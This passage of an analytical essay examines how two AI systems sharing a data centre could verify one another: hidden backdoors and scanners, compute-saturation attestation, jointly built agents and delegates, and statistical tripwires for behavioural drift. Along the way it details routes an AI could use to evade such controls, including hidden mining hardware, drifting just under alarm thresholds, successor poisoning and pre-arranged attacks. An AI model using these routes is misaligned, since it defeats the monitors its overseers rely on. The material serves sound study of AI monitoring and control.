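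The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the weights. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. An inspector who receives the weights, the data and those random numbers still cannot efficiently detect the tampering, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of learner, one of them a network with a single hidden layer.

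A therefore cannot expect any detector to work on every network. The proofs don't show that anyone can hide a plan this well in a large language model, or that ordinary training would produce one. These backdoors also need an accomplice to deliver the signature, whereas a patient defector responds to circumstances it can recognise for itself, and A may be able to work out what those are.

If A does fear a signature, limiting B's input only partly helps, because an accomplice could hide a signature in the last digits of a series of temperature readings, much as the bank's customers do with the loan amount. A could round the readings or add random noise to them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse added noise as a defence against backdoors in general, and warn that it can fail if the trainer knows in advance what noise to expect. They also show that their signature-based backdoors can survive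 further training, so A could not safely assume that a little retraining had removed one from B.

They suggest checking how a model was trained as well as the resulting model. If the random numbers used in training are the danger, the inspector can supply them, or several parties can generate them jointly. It is too late to do this for a B that already exists, but it would work for an agent that A and B had yet to build.

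### What detectors can find now

Detectors can still catch less carefully hidden backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested a scanner on language models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It identified 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to a secret phrase, and five of six that wrote insecure code on cue. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

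The scanner's task is easier because approximate versions of most triggers can also set off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an adversary could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They also mainly tested fixed phrases rather than triggers that depend on the situation. A patient defector's trigger is a judgement about whether it would get away with something, and that might never be worded the same way twice.

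*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can point to the subject of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. One test model misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about being deployed highest, though none of them produced the misbehaviour. A similar hint about B would show A where to look, but it could be hard to interpret. If the method showed that B reacts strongly to news about A's guards, B might be planning an attack, or it might just be good at defending its own half of the building.

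### Showing that no other code runs

Even if B has no hidden plan, something else on its machines might have one. Attestation, the signed statement from B's hardware, can show that the agreed program is running on a given chip, but not that B's other chips are idle.

One proposal is to keep those chips too busy to do anything else. Suppose B has 1,000 chips and the agreed program needs 600. A sends a stream of puzzles, each containing a fresh random number so that B cannot prepare answers in advance. To solve a puzzle, B must find a number that, when hashed together with A's number, gives a hash beginning with 48 zero bits. The only known way is trial and error, which takes about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> attempts on average, but A can check an answer with a single hash. If each chip makes 10 billion attempts a second, the 400 spare chips need about 70 seconds per puzzle. As long as answers arrive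 at that rate, the spare chips appear to have no time for anything else.

The calculation depends on A knowing how much computing power B has. B could run slowly while A measured its capacity, or hide some chips. It could also find a faster way to solve the puzzles. A single machine built for mining Bitcoin makes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> attempts a second, 50 times as many as the 400 chips together. B could hide one, use it to answer every puzzle on time, and keep all 400 chips free for other work. A could instead set tasks for which B's chips are already close to the best hardware available, such as multiplying large matrices, but it could not rule out that B had a better algorithm and kept it secret. B might also send the puzzles to machines in another building.

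The margin of error is a problem even when B has no way of deceiving A. If A's estimate is accurate to 1 per cent, ten chips remain unaccounted for, and a program that sends the order for an attack needs far less than one chip to run.

The scheme also wastes 40 per cent of B's half on puzzles that nobody needs solved, although A and B made their agreement so that they could put machines to productive work. If B has no use for the spare chips, the parties could unplug them and lock the room. If B does have a use for them, the parties could give the chips useful jobs whose results A can check easily. With either option, A would learn more about this building than about any other place where B has machines.

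### Copies, successors and earlier arrangements

If B has 32 billion weights, a copy would fit on a memory card. B or its owner could have made one before the freeze and set it to start later. If A was right about B, an unaltered copy given the same context should keep the promise too. The danger comes from a copy that somebody retrains, or one that is started with a different account of what A has done.

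A also needs to know that it inspected the right system. B might present a version prepared for inspection while the original directs events from elsewhere. Reading the weights directly from the machines that run B's half would show which system those machines run. It would reveal nothing about an original that gives them orders from outside, so A should also ask whose instructions B follows.

Successors are a more ordinary problem, because companies regularly replace their models. The new model made no promise, and A has never inspected it. The agreement can require B's owner to let A inspect any replacement before it takes over the machines, and can end if the owner refuses. Stopping B from influencing the replacement is harder. B might do so just by writing some of the replacement's training data, which could carry the hidden signals that Cloud and colleagues found between closely matched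 models.

B may also have made arrangements before the inspection. It could hire a firm to cut A's power in six months' time, then delete every record of the deal. When A inspected it, B would not know about the plan, so it would deny having one, pass any test of honesty, and keep its own promise. A could look for traces outside B, in payment records and logs of outgoing messages. It could also wait before relaxing its defences, but B could have set a later date.

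A promise about B's conduct fails in all these cases, so A may prefer a term about what happens to its own machines. B could place a deposit with an outside party and forfeit it if anyone attacks A's half, whether the attacker is B, a copy, a successor or a hired firm. A would no longer have to trace the attack back to B. But a third party could then attack A to hurt B, or A could stage an attack on itself to collect the money, so whoever held the deposit would need some way to recognize such attacks.

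### A jointly built agent

Wei Dai and Tim Freeman proposed a more thorough remedy on a mailing list about advanced AI. In Freeman's version, an AI proves what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other party watches, then handing everything it controls to the rebuilt version. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs could build a single new agent and transfer their resources to it.

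Dai compares AIs to companies, which can either trade or merge. Two companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this, but a larger company spends more on getting its managers and staff to serve its interests. Two AIs could avoid that problem by merging into a new agent whose only interests are the ones they agreed on. They would need to check the agent only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying the code of an existing AI. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

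For A and B, the process might go like this:

1. They negotiate the design of a new agent, C.
2. They build C in a place that both can watch, from parts and data that both have checked.
3. Each transfers its half of the machines to C.
4. C runs the whole building according to the agreed goals, and A and B shut down or carry on without the machines.

Without a safeguard, whichever of A and B transfers its machines to C first could end up with nothing. They can prevent this by designing C to follow the joint plan only when it has both sets of machines. If only A transfers its machines, C uses them exactly as A would have, and likewise for B.

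With the earlier payoffs, A and B each get 3 if both transfer. If only A transfers, C has only A's machines and defects, so B gets 1 at best. B therefore does better by transferring, and so does A. The reasoning resembles program equilibrium, but here nobody can swap the program afterwards because C controls the machines.

In Dai's proposal, A and B merge into C, which maximises a weighted average of what A and B want. Two months later, Dai noticed a complication in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Two AIs that are rational by the usual standard may be willing to merge only into an AI that is not.

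For example, suppose A and B both want a machine that they cannot share. Each would accept a coin toss for it, but neither would let the other simply have it. If they build an agent, C, that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, C values the toss at the average of its two outcomes, so it never prefers the toss to the better outcome. If its weights favour A even slightly, it gives A the machine. A and B could avoid this by tossing the coin before they build C and using the result to set the weights.

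A more basic difficulty is that nobody can extract a list of what a present-day AI wants, so there would be no two lists to average. A and B would probably have to train C on examples of decisions they both approve. Building C would also take a long time. At the speed assumed earlier, training a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk would occupy the 2,000 chips in the two halves for nearly five months.

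The main objection is that C recreates the original problem. A now has to wonder whether C, rather than B, will keep the promise, and C is the kind of code that A couldn't read when it inspected B. B could also secretly build a second agent, or hold back some machines and attack once A had given up its own.

A can know much more about C than it could about B, because it watches C from the beginning. C has no private memories and has made no earlier arrangements. A and B can choose C's starting random numbers jointly, which blocks the method Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide a backdoor from anyone reading the weights. They can also exclude training data that either of them wrote. A still won't understand everything C has learned, and C might turn out badly by accident. But B would not have designed C's faults to escape A's notice, so ordinary testing would find them more reliably.

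The reply is weaker against a secret second agent. A can watch C being built without learning anything about what B is doing elsewhere, so A has to rely on C being strong enough, with nearly all the machines in the building, to deal with whatever B has kept. That seems reasonable if B has hidden 5 per cent of its machines, but much less so if most of B's power was never in the building.

### A delegate that holds only what is at stake

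A and B could hand over much less, giving a frozen delegate like the gatekeeper network control of only the assets that the agreement concerns. Here those might be the connection between the two halves and the switches that can cut off either side's power. A and B would keep everything else and could change as they like.

People have suggested similar arrangements for deals between humans and AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers how a company might pay for safety help from an AI that may be secretly pursuing its own goals. The company would make an earmarked donation to a foundation responsible for furthering the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure for trading with partially misaligned AIs, has each side build a delegate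 that it trusts. The delegates negotiate inside a secure environment, because a fair deal may require them to disclose secrets that either side could otherwise take and exploit.

A delegate makes copies and successors less important. If the power switches respond only to the delegate, a retrained copy of B has no more control over them than a stranger, and A doesn't need to find the copy. The same is true of B itself if it turns out to be a patient defector, as long as its planned attack depends on those switches.

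| | Jointly built agent | Frozen delegate |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Everything both sides transfer | Only the assets named in the agreement |
| What A has to check | The goals and judgement of a highly capable system | The decisions of a system with a few narrow jobs |
| What B can still do | Use whatever it hid or kept elsewhere | Use all its other machines |
| What A loses if it fails | Possibly the whole data centre | The named assets, and any harm they make possible |
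| Whether A can withdraw | Probably not | Yes, if the agreement allows it |

The confidence A needs depends on how much it stands to lose. A joint agent puts everything at stake, so A needs confidence close to 0.91. With a delegate, A needs less, perhaps only one third, if the delegate's failure would not give B a way to take the rest.

The delegate could contain a hidden plan of its own, particularly if B built it. A and B should therefore build it together, as they would build C. Building a network jointly is much more practical when it is small than when it has to run the whole building.

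It protects only what they can put under its control. B could still hire someone to damage A's cooling pipes, or attack over the internet from another building. A would have to keep enough of its guard to meet those threats, so the deal would free fewer of its machines for other work.

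## Tripwires that end an agreement when an AI drifts

Once A has moved its guards to other work, it needs a rule for calling them back. If A waits until B does something worrying before arguing about what it means, B can use the delay. A tripwire avoids this by fixing a measurement, a threshold and a consequence in advance. For example, A and B might agree to meter B's power use and lock the connection between the two halves as soon as B draws more than 60 per cent of the building's supply.

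Some tripwires prevent a breach, and others only reveal one. If the connection opens only while B's hardware reports the agreed hash, a changed B cannot get through. If an alarm sounds when A's machines stop responding, A has already lost them. Such an alarm helps only if A can still respond, or if B behaves better because it expects A to find out. Many tripwires fall between these two kinds because they measure something that A expects to change before B attacks. An AI that already plans to attack under certain conditions may show no such change beforehand.

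### What A can measure

| Measurement | What a change would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the loaded weights and program | B no longer runs the inspected system | Covers neither B's memory nor its other machines |
| Answers to fixed test questions | B responds differently to the same questions | B may recognise the questions, and answers can vary by chance |
| Activity inside the network | B processes the same input differently | It is hard to know which activity matters |
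| Conduct, such as power use and messages | B is doing something new | The change may come too late or have an innocent cause |

A hash almost never changes by accident on untampered hardware, so a single mismatch can be enough to trigger the tripwire. Fixed questions need more care, because A has to ask them with B's current memory loaded to detect drift that comes from that memory, and some harmless differences in B's answers are then likely.

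Internal activity can change for harmless reasons too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how close a model's internal activity stays to its usual assistant character. In simulated conversations, the activity stayed within the normal range when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from that character when the topic was philosophy or the conversation resembled therapy. A tripwire on this measure might therefore end the agreement over a harmless conversation, such as one of B's customers asking about free will.

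Internal readings can also reveal a change that a model's answers don't show. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked the models a fixed set of questions, such as whether they would accept a shutdown, and took readings inside the network. In a Llama model, the answers and the readings moved together as the harmful share rose. In a Qwen model that reasons before it answers, the readings moved steadily, but the answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. They changed clearly only at 90 per cent. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the Qwen model's answers moved with the readings.

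B could therefore pass every test in its normal mode and then behave differently after its owner shortened its reasoning to save money. A should test both modes. Kaplan also found that the change was concentrated in particular areas, so a single overall score would not have shown it. A good score on medical questions shouldn't cancel out a bad one on questions about A's machines.

### Tests for a changed model

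Customers who use a language model over the internet have a milder version of A's problem. They see only the text that comes back, and the provider may have altered the model or replaced it with a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a set of answers from the provider with a set from the genuine model. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculate

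distance = average matches within the genuine set + average matches within the provider's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If answers within each set match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. The distance averages zero when both sets come from the same model. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times, recalculating the distance each time.

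The test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of catching a model that the provider had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts with about ten answers to each and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify a provider, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

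Newer methods need far less text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie. To find these prompts, they send random short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each prompt, and later send five prompts three times each to see whether the mix of answers has changed.

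Given one changed and one unchanged model, this test would rate the changed one as more suspicious 90 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while the best older method cost $67 a year and did almost as well. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services. One of these changes matched a public notice that the company had redirected requests to a different model.

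A single prompt on which two tokens are tied is weak evidence of drift, because an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. If B's execution is deterministic, B will break each tie the same way every time, so A can search its copy of B for near-ties, give B each of those prompts once, and treat any mismatch with the copy as a breach. If B also reveals its token probabilities, A could use the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which detects one step of fine-tuning from a single output token per request.

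All this assumes that the system answering the questions also makes the decisions. But a provider can send only some requests to a substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for that case, using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) also allows for legitimate differences in settings. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the genuine model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

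On 26 honest services, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, 200 requests gave at least a 69 per cent chance of detection in 13 of 16 settings. The rank-based test and the test of Gao and colleagues detected nothing in a matched comparison. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* also detected nothing, even with 400 requests. That is a bad sign for A, because a slightly retrained B would resemble the original even more closely.

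| Test | Answers needed per check | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | about 250 | 5% false alarms; misses a median 23% of altered models |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15, of one token each | ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time |
| *API-TAIL*, with a tenth of answers substituted | 200 | up to 6.9% false alarms; misses between none and all, depending on the substitute |

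### Adding up evidence over many checks

Even an accurate test makes a poor tripwire if A repeats it often and one alarm ends the agreement. Suppose each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in 1,000 checks is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

If A checked an honest B every hour, B would have a 63 per cent chance of losing the deal to a false alarm within six weeks. If A reacted only to more extreme results, false alarms would be rarer, but A would miss a drift that made every result slightly odd. Adding up small pieces of evidence across checks works better.

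The standard way to do this is the CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it in their survey of the field. After each check, A updates a running total:

new total = old total + evidence from this check, or 0 if that is negative

evidence = ln(chance of the result if B has drifted / chance of the result if B has not)

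A raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so B cannot use months of good behaviour to offset bad behaviour later.

Suppose B normally gives an odd answer to 1 per cent of questions, and A fears a drift that would raise this to 2.7 per cent. An odd answer adds ln(2.7/1) = 0.99 to the total, and a normal one adds ln(97.3/99) = −0.017. One odd answer, ten normal ones and another odd one bring the total to 0.99 − 0.17 + 0.99 = 1.81.

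A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with random numbers whose average rises slightly after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 numbers after the change. With a threshold of 1, there would have been a false alarm at the 112th number. When false alarms are rare, the best possible average delay is approximately

delay = ln(average number of checks between false alarms) / information per check

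The information per check is the average evidence, in nats, that a check provides once B has drifted. In the example it is 0.027 × 0.99 − 0.973 × 0.017, or about 0.01. If A will accept one false alarm per million checks, the delay is 13.8 / 0.01, or about 1,400 checks. A drastic change shows up much sooner. For example, if every answer became odd, the total would pass 13.8 after 14 checks.

Real detectors can perform much worse than this. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to a monitor meant to detect when a language model starts making things up. The formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, but the best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, and they caught fewer than a third. Much of the gap arose because the detector's score used less than a quarter of the information in the data. If A's score used equally little, 1,400 checks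 would become more than 6,000.

CUSUM will also raise a false alarm about an honest B if the agreement lasts long enough. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) gives a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the agreement. The method needs a simulator of the system under test, and A can use its copy of B.

1. A starts with one unit of pretend money.
2. A puts a question to B and runs its copy nine times on the same question.
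3. A program gives each of the ten answers a score, with higher scores for answers more typical of a changed B.
4. A multiplies its money by ten times the share of the total score that B's answer received.

If B has not changed, its answer is another draw from the same source, so the multiplier averages 1. The chance that A's money ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent, however often A looks. In Bortolato's test on a commercial language model, choosing each question based on earlier answers cut the number of questions by up to 61 per cent. But A must run the copy in the same state as B, including B's current memory, or A may accuse an honest B. The money also tends to shrink while B stays honest, so this method may take longer than CUSUM to detect a drift that starts late.

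### Whether the alarm comes in time

The time needed for 1,400 checks depends on how often A can check. The table keeps the information per check at 0.01 nats and allows one false alarm every million minutes, or about two years.

| Frequency of checks | Checks before the alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | about 970 | 41 days |
| Every minute | about 1,400 | 23 hours |
| Every second | about 1,800 | 30 minutes |

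Checking more often helps a lot if each check brings fresh evidence, which repeating the same question every second would not. But a defector may need very little time. B could open a power switch in under a second, and fine-tuning a copy of itself might take 24 minutes on one chip, by the estimate used earlier. Even the fastest schedule in the table would be too slow against attacks like these, though it could still catch a change in B that builds up over weeks.

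A gains more by choosing a better measurement than by tolerating false alarms. Suppose B must clear its customers' work off half its chips before it can attack, and a meter on the power line gives 1 nat of evidence per check instead of 0.01. With checks every second, the detection delay drops from 30 minutes to 18 seconds. Accepting 100 times as many false alarms would shorten it by only about a quarter. A should work out what B would have to do before an attack and set the tripwire to detect that. If B could attack without preparation, A needs a lock that stays shut by default.

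### Why honest parties sometimes punish each other

As in the leader-follower game described earlier, A has to act on some alarms even though they may be false. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how this can hurt honest parties. It studies a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Members see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price could mean that somebody has cheated or just that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the members return to ordinary competition for a while. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The members still have to carry out these price wars, because if they forgave low prices, each would gain by cheating.

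Suppose A and B face their Prisoner's Dilemma every day, with the payoffs used earlier. An honest day trips the wire 1 per cent of the time, and a day with a betrayal trips it half the time. After an alarm, both return to guarding for T days and get 1 a day instead of 3. A betrayal gains 2 at once, but it raises the chance of a pause by 49 percentage points, and the pause costs 2T. If both care about later days as much as today, betrayal doesn't pay when

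0.49 × 2T > 2

A pause of three days is therefore enough. False alarms would pause two honest parties for about three days per 100 days of cooperation. If the first alarm permanently ended the agreement, the agreement would last only 100 days on average.

Like reputation, the threat of a pause deters B only if it cannot win the whole data centre in one move.

### Tripping the wire on purpose

An agreement that ends automatically gives each party a way out. Suppose another data centre offers B a better deal when B's agreement with A has six months left. B could end the agreement by changing one bit of its weights file so that the hash check fails.

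A fine would discourage B from faking an alarm, but an honest B would also have to pay it after a false alarm. The parties could instead let either side leave openly after a notice period, and have a tripped wire start the same period. B would then gain nothing by faking an alarm. A can also cause an alarm, for instance by sending B disturbing messages until its answers become odd, so neither party should collect any fine or run the measurement alone.

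### Drifting just under the threshold

B could also change slowly enough to avoid an alarm. In the CUSUM example, the total tends to rise only if more than about 1.7 per cent of B's answers are odd. B could go from 1 to 1.6 per cent and stay there, and it would probably take an unlucky run to trigger the alarm. A should therefore set the threshold at a level of drift it could accept permanently. A can also keep its questions and thresholds private, giving B a hash of them at the start so that A cannot alter them later.

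The problem is worse if A measures drift from B's recent behaviour. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to update their memories to stay accurate. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while one that compared each reading with the previous 200 rarely raised an alarm.

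Helm and colleagues then made one agent a saboteur that replaced a growing share of its answers with a set phrase, up to three-quarters. The change was easy to detect with the moving baseline when it took ten rounds. Over 800 rounds, the baseline moved along with the agent and the readings mostly stayed within the limits. The slow attack also did lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

Suppose B drifts by a thousandth of its normal random variation between checks. The average of the last 200 readings lags about 100 checks behind, so B never appears to have moved by more than a tenth of the normal variation. After 10,000 checks, or about a week at one check a minute, it has moved by ten times the normal variation. Helm and colleagues prove that drift this gradual can evade any moving baseline of this kind, up to some limit on the total change. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its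 baseline also moves. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and catch every slow defector.

A and B can partly avoid this conflict because they don't need one baseline for everything. B's knowledge of its customers or the weather may change freely, but its answers about whether it would enter A's half of the building should stay the same as they were at the inspection, so A can compare those answers to a fixed baseline.

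### What should happen after an alarm

The response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose B has a one in 10,000 chance of drifting before any given check, and the test always catches drift but also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. Only about 9 per cent of alarms would then be true. Ending a valuable agreement on that evidence would usually be a mistake, though a short pause could be sensible.

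Termination can also start the conflict that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Suppose a false alarm ends the deal while A's guards are an hour away. B can now expect a payoff of 1 instead of 3 if it does nothing, and its chance to seize A's machines for a payoff of 5 will disappear when the guards return. B therefore has a reason to attack that it did not have before the alarm. A can work this out and may strike first.

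An alarm should first restore A's protection, for example by locking the connection and recalling the guards. B should keep receiving the agreement's benefits until that is done. Both parties should hear the alarm at the same time, because either could use a head start to attack.

Several responses are milder than termination. For ordinary language-model services, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests recalibrating the system, auditing it, asking a person to review it, switching to a fallback or suspending one feature. The table compares the main choices for A and B.

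| Response | What it achieves | Cost of a false alarm | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops risky activity while the parties investigate | Hours or days of lost work | B attacks by a route that the pause leaves open |
| Re-inspection | Gives A fresh evidence about B | Time and computing power | It misses whatever the first inspection missed |
| Return to the inspected state | Undoes changes to B's weights and context | Everything B has learned since | A plan already present at the inspection survives |
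| Termination | Ends A's reliance on B | The whole value of the deal | It may start a fight |

The parties can use tripwires in sequence. An alarm might trigger a pause and a second test with new questions, and the agreement might end only if B fails both tests. If each test gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times and the errors are independent, requiring two failures cuts the chance of a false ending over 1,000 checks from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The same unusual memory could cause both errors, so the second test should use a different kind of measurement. A also misses more real drift this way, because two independent tests that each catch 90 per cent of cases will together confirm only 81 per cent. The pause should therefore stay in force until A has investigated the first alarm, even if B passes the second test.

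### Telling drift from learning

B may change its answers only because it has learned something. If B used to say that the cooling system was sound and now says that it leaks, A would want that change. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish learning from drift, and these can give different results for the same AI.

One way to detect drift is to check whether an update changed only what it was meant to change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) scores a model separately on facts that have changed in the world and facts that have not. Good learning should raise the first score without lowering the second. All but one of the methods that changed the model's weights moved the two scores in opposite directions. Writing new facts into the prompt gave the best results on the changed facts but made the model worse on the stable ones. So an update may also change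 an AI in ways its owner did not intend.

*CapTrack* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Many of the models it examined kept their abilities while their habits shifted, and it lets those who know the model's intended use decide whether a shift is harmful. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures how far and how quickly training changes a model's positions on questions of value, such as whether a country should stop immigration. By this standard, B could learn any number of facts without drifting, as long as its values did not change.

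Another approach sets a tolerance for change, whatever the cause. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test that lets the tester choose how far a behaviour may move before the change counts. Its guarantee on false alarms holds however often the tester checks. A could let B's tone vary widely but allow almost no change in B's willingness to enter A's half. The parties have to set the tolerance themselves, because they can't work out from statistics how much change is dangerous.

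Perhaps the fairest test for A and B is to consult a fresh copy of the inspected B. If the copy is told what the current B has learned and makes the same decision as the current B, the new facts explain the change.

Even that test can miss a danger to A. If B would always have attacked a weak enough guard, learning when A's guard is weakest makes B dangerous without any drift. A fresh copy with the same information would act just as B does. The agreement should therefore let A call its guards back when B learns certain things, without having to show that B has changed.

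## What the mechanisms cost in capability and adaptability

Even if every mechanism works, B gives up some speed to be trusted, a few per cent for attestation and perhaps 4 to 15 per cent for determinism. It may lose more by ceasing to improve while the building, its customers and its competitors change. With the payoffs used earlier, the deal is worth at most 2 to B, so B should refuse it if the lost learning would be worth more than that.

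### How a frozen AI goes out of date

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that most AIs trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after release, because conditions drift from those they were trained on. B's prices might change what its customers ask for. Its pumps will wear out, its owner may set new priorities, and eventually something will happen that no training data covered. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. A controller with a fixed policy (its rule for choosing actions) failed as the friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

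Two commercial cases in the same paper suggest how much learning after release can be worth. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns every 1.5 to 2 hours from which suggestions people accept. It came to make 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. In 2021 the ride company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers keep learning from the results. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by over $30 million. Lyft measured the gain by alternating between matching methods, which makes it more credible, but the new method may have differed in more than its ability to learn.

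Both systems make one narrow kind of decision and get feedback almost at once. B would get much less feedback about rare events such as power failures, so it would lose less from a freeze there. A program that has solved checkers loses nothing from a freeze, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge.

Most language models fall in between, with new versions every few months. Missing facts are the easiest loss to repair. B doesn't need new weights to learn that the building has a new pump, because its program can put that fact in the context, but skills are harder to write down.

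### What a memory can recover

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much a model with fixed weights gains from keeping notes. The models worked as customer-service agents for a bank, on 97 tasks from a standard test. For each task, a model had to search about 700 policy documents, talk to a simulated customer and make the right changes in a database. Each model tried every task four times. After each attempt it could write down a rule for what to do in a particular situation, and search its rules during later attempts.

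In one version of the experiment, the model received only a signal of whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model | Notes | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Own, from success or failure alone | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
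| Mistral Large | Claude's finished notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's finished notes | 31.4% | 46 |

When the models wrote their own notes, the gains appeared only after the first attempt. With corrections, Claude solved 26 tasks on its first try and 48 on its fourth, while its results without notes stayed flat. Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes.

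The experiment favours memory in some respects. The models attempted the same tasks four times, the feedback was always right, and nobody tested the notes on new kinds of task. Each condition ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory software. Even so, Mistral solved only 23 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions for every task it had failed. After solving a task with the help of corrections, it failed the same task on the next attempt about a third of the time.

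Still, the results suggest that clearing B's memory could reduce its capability more than freezing its weights. If the program deleted B's notes after every conversation, a B like Claude would stay at about 25 per cent instead of approaching 50. A could instead review the notes and then freeze them too, which would sacrifice less capability. Tablan and colleagues gave each model the other's finished notes to read but not add to. Both models improved, and Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own. B could therefore start the agreement with a large library of approved notes and wait until the next review to add to it.

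### The frozen novice

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that such notes cannot replace learning in the weights. They draw on research about physics students, in which novices grouped problems by appearance, such as those with an inclined plane, and experts by principle, such as the conservation of energy. An agent that only adds to its notes starts every session with the same weights, so on this view it remains a novice however many notes it accumulates.

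Their main theorem is about combining things that the agent has met separately. Suppose B's building can have 100 kinds of fault, and B must respond correctly when any two occur together. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Let c be the share of pairs for which B has a stored example, and a the highest accuracy it can reach on the others by reasoning from the examples it has. Then

overall accuracy ≤ c + (1 − c) × a

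To be right 90 per cent of the time, B needs c to be at least (0.9 − a) / (1 − a).

| Accuracy on pairs without an example (a) | Stored pairs needed, out of 4,950 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,960 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 89% | 450 |
| 90% or more | no minimum |

With 1,000 kinds of fault, B would need about 100 times as many examples as before. A learner that could work out the underlying rule might need only ten times as many, or no extra examples if the rule were simple enough.

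The argument depends heavily on a staying below the target. Language models can often infer a rule from a few examples, and a note can also state the rule directly. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem sets no minimum once a model does this well enough. They expect the limit to matter for specialised subjects that were rare in the original training data, such as new clinical procedures. In the bank test, earlier models succeeded at best about 40 per cent of the time even with the necessary documents in their prompts, which gives this some support. But a model can fail a long conversation for many reasons other than being unable to combine rules.

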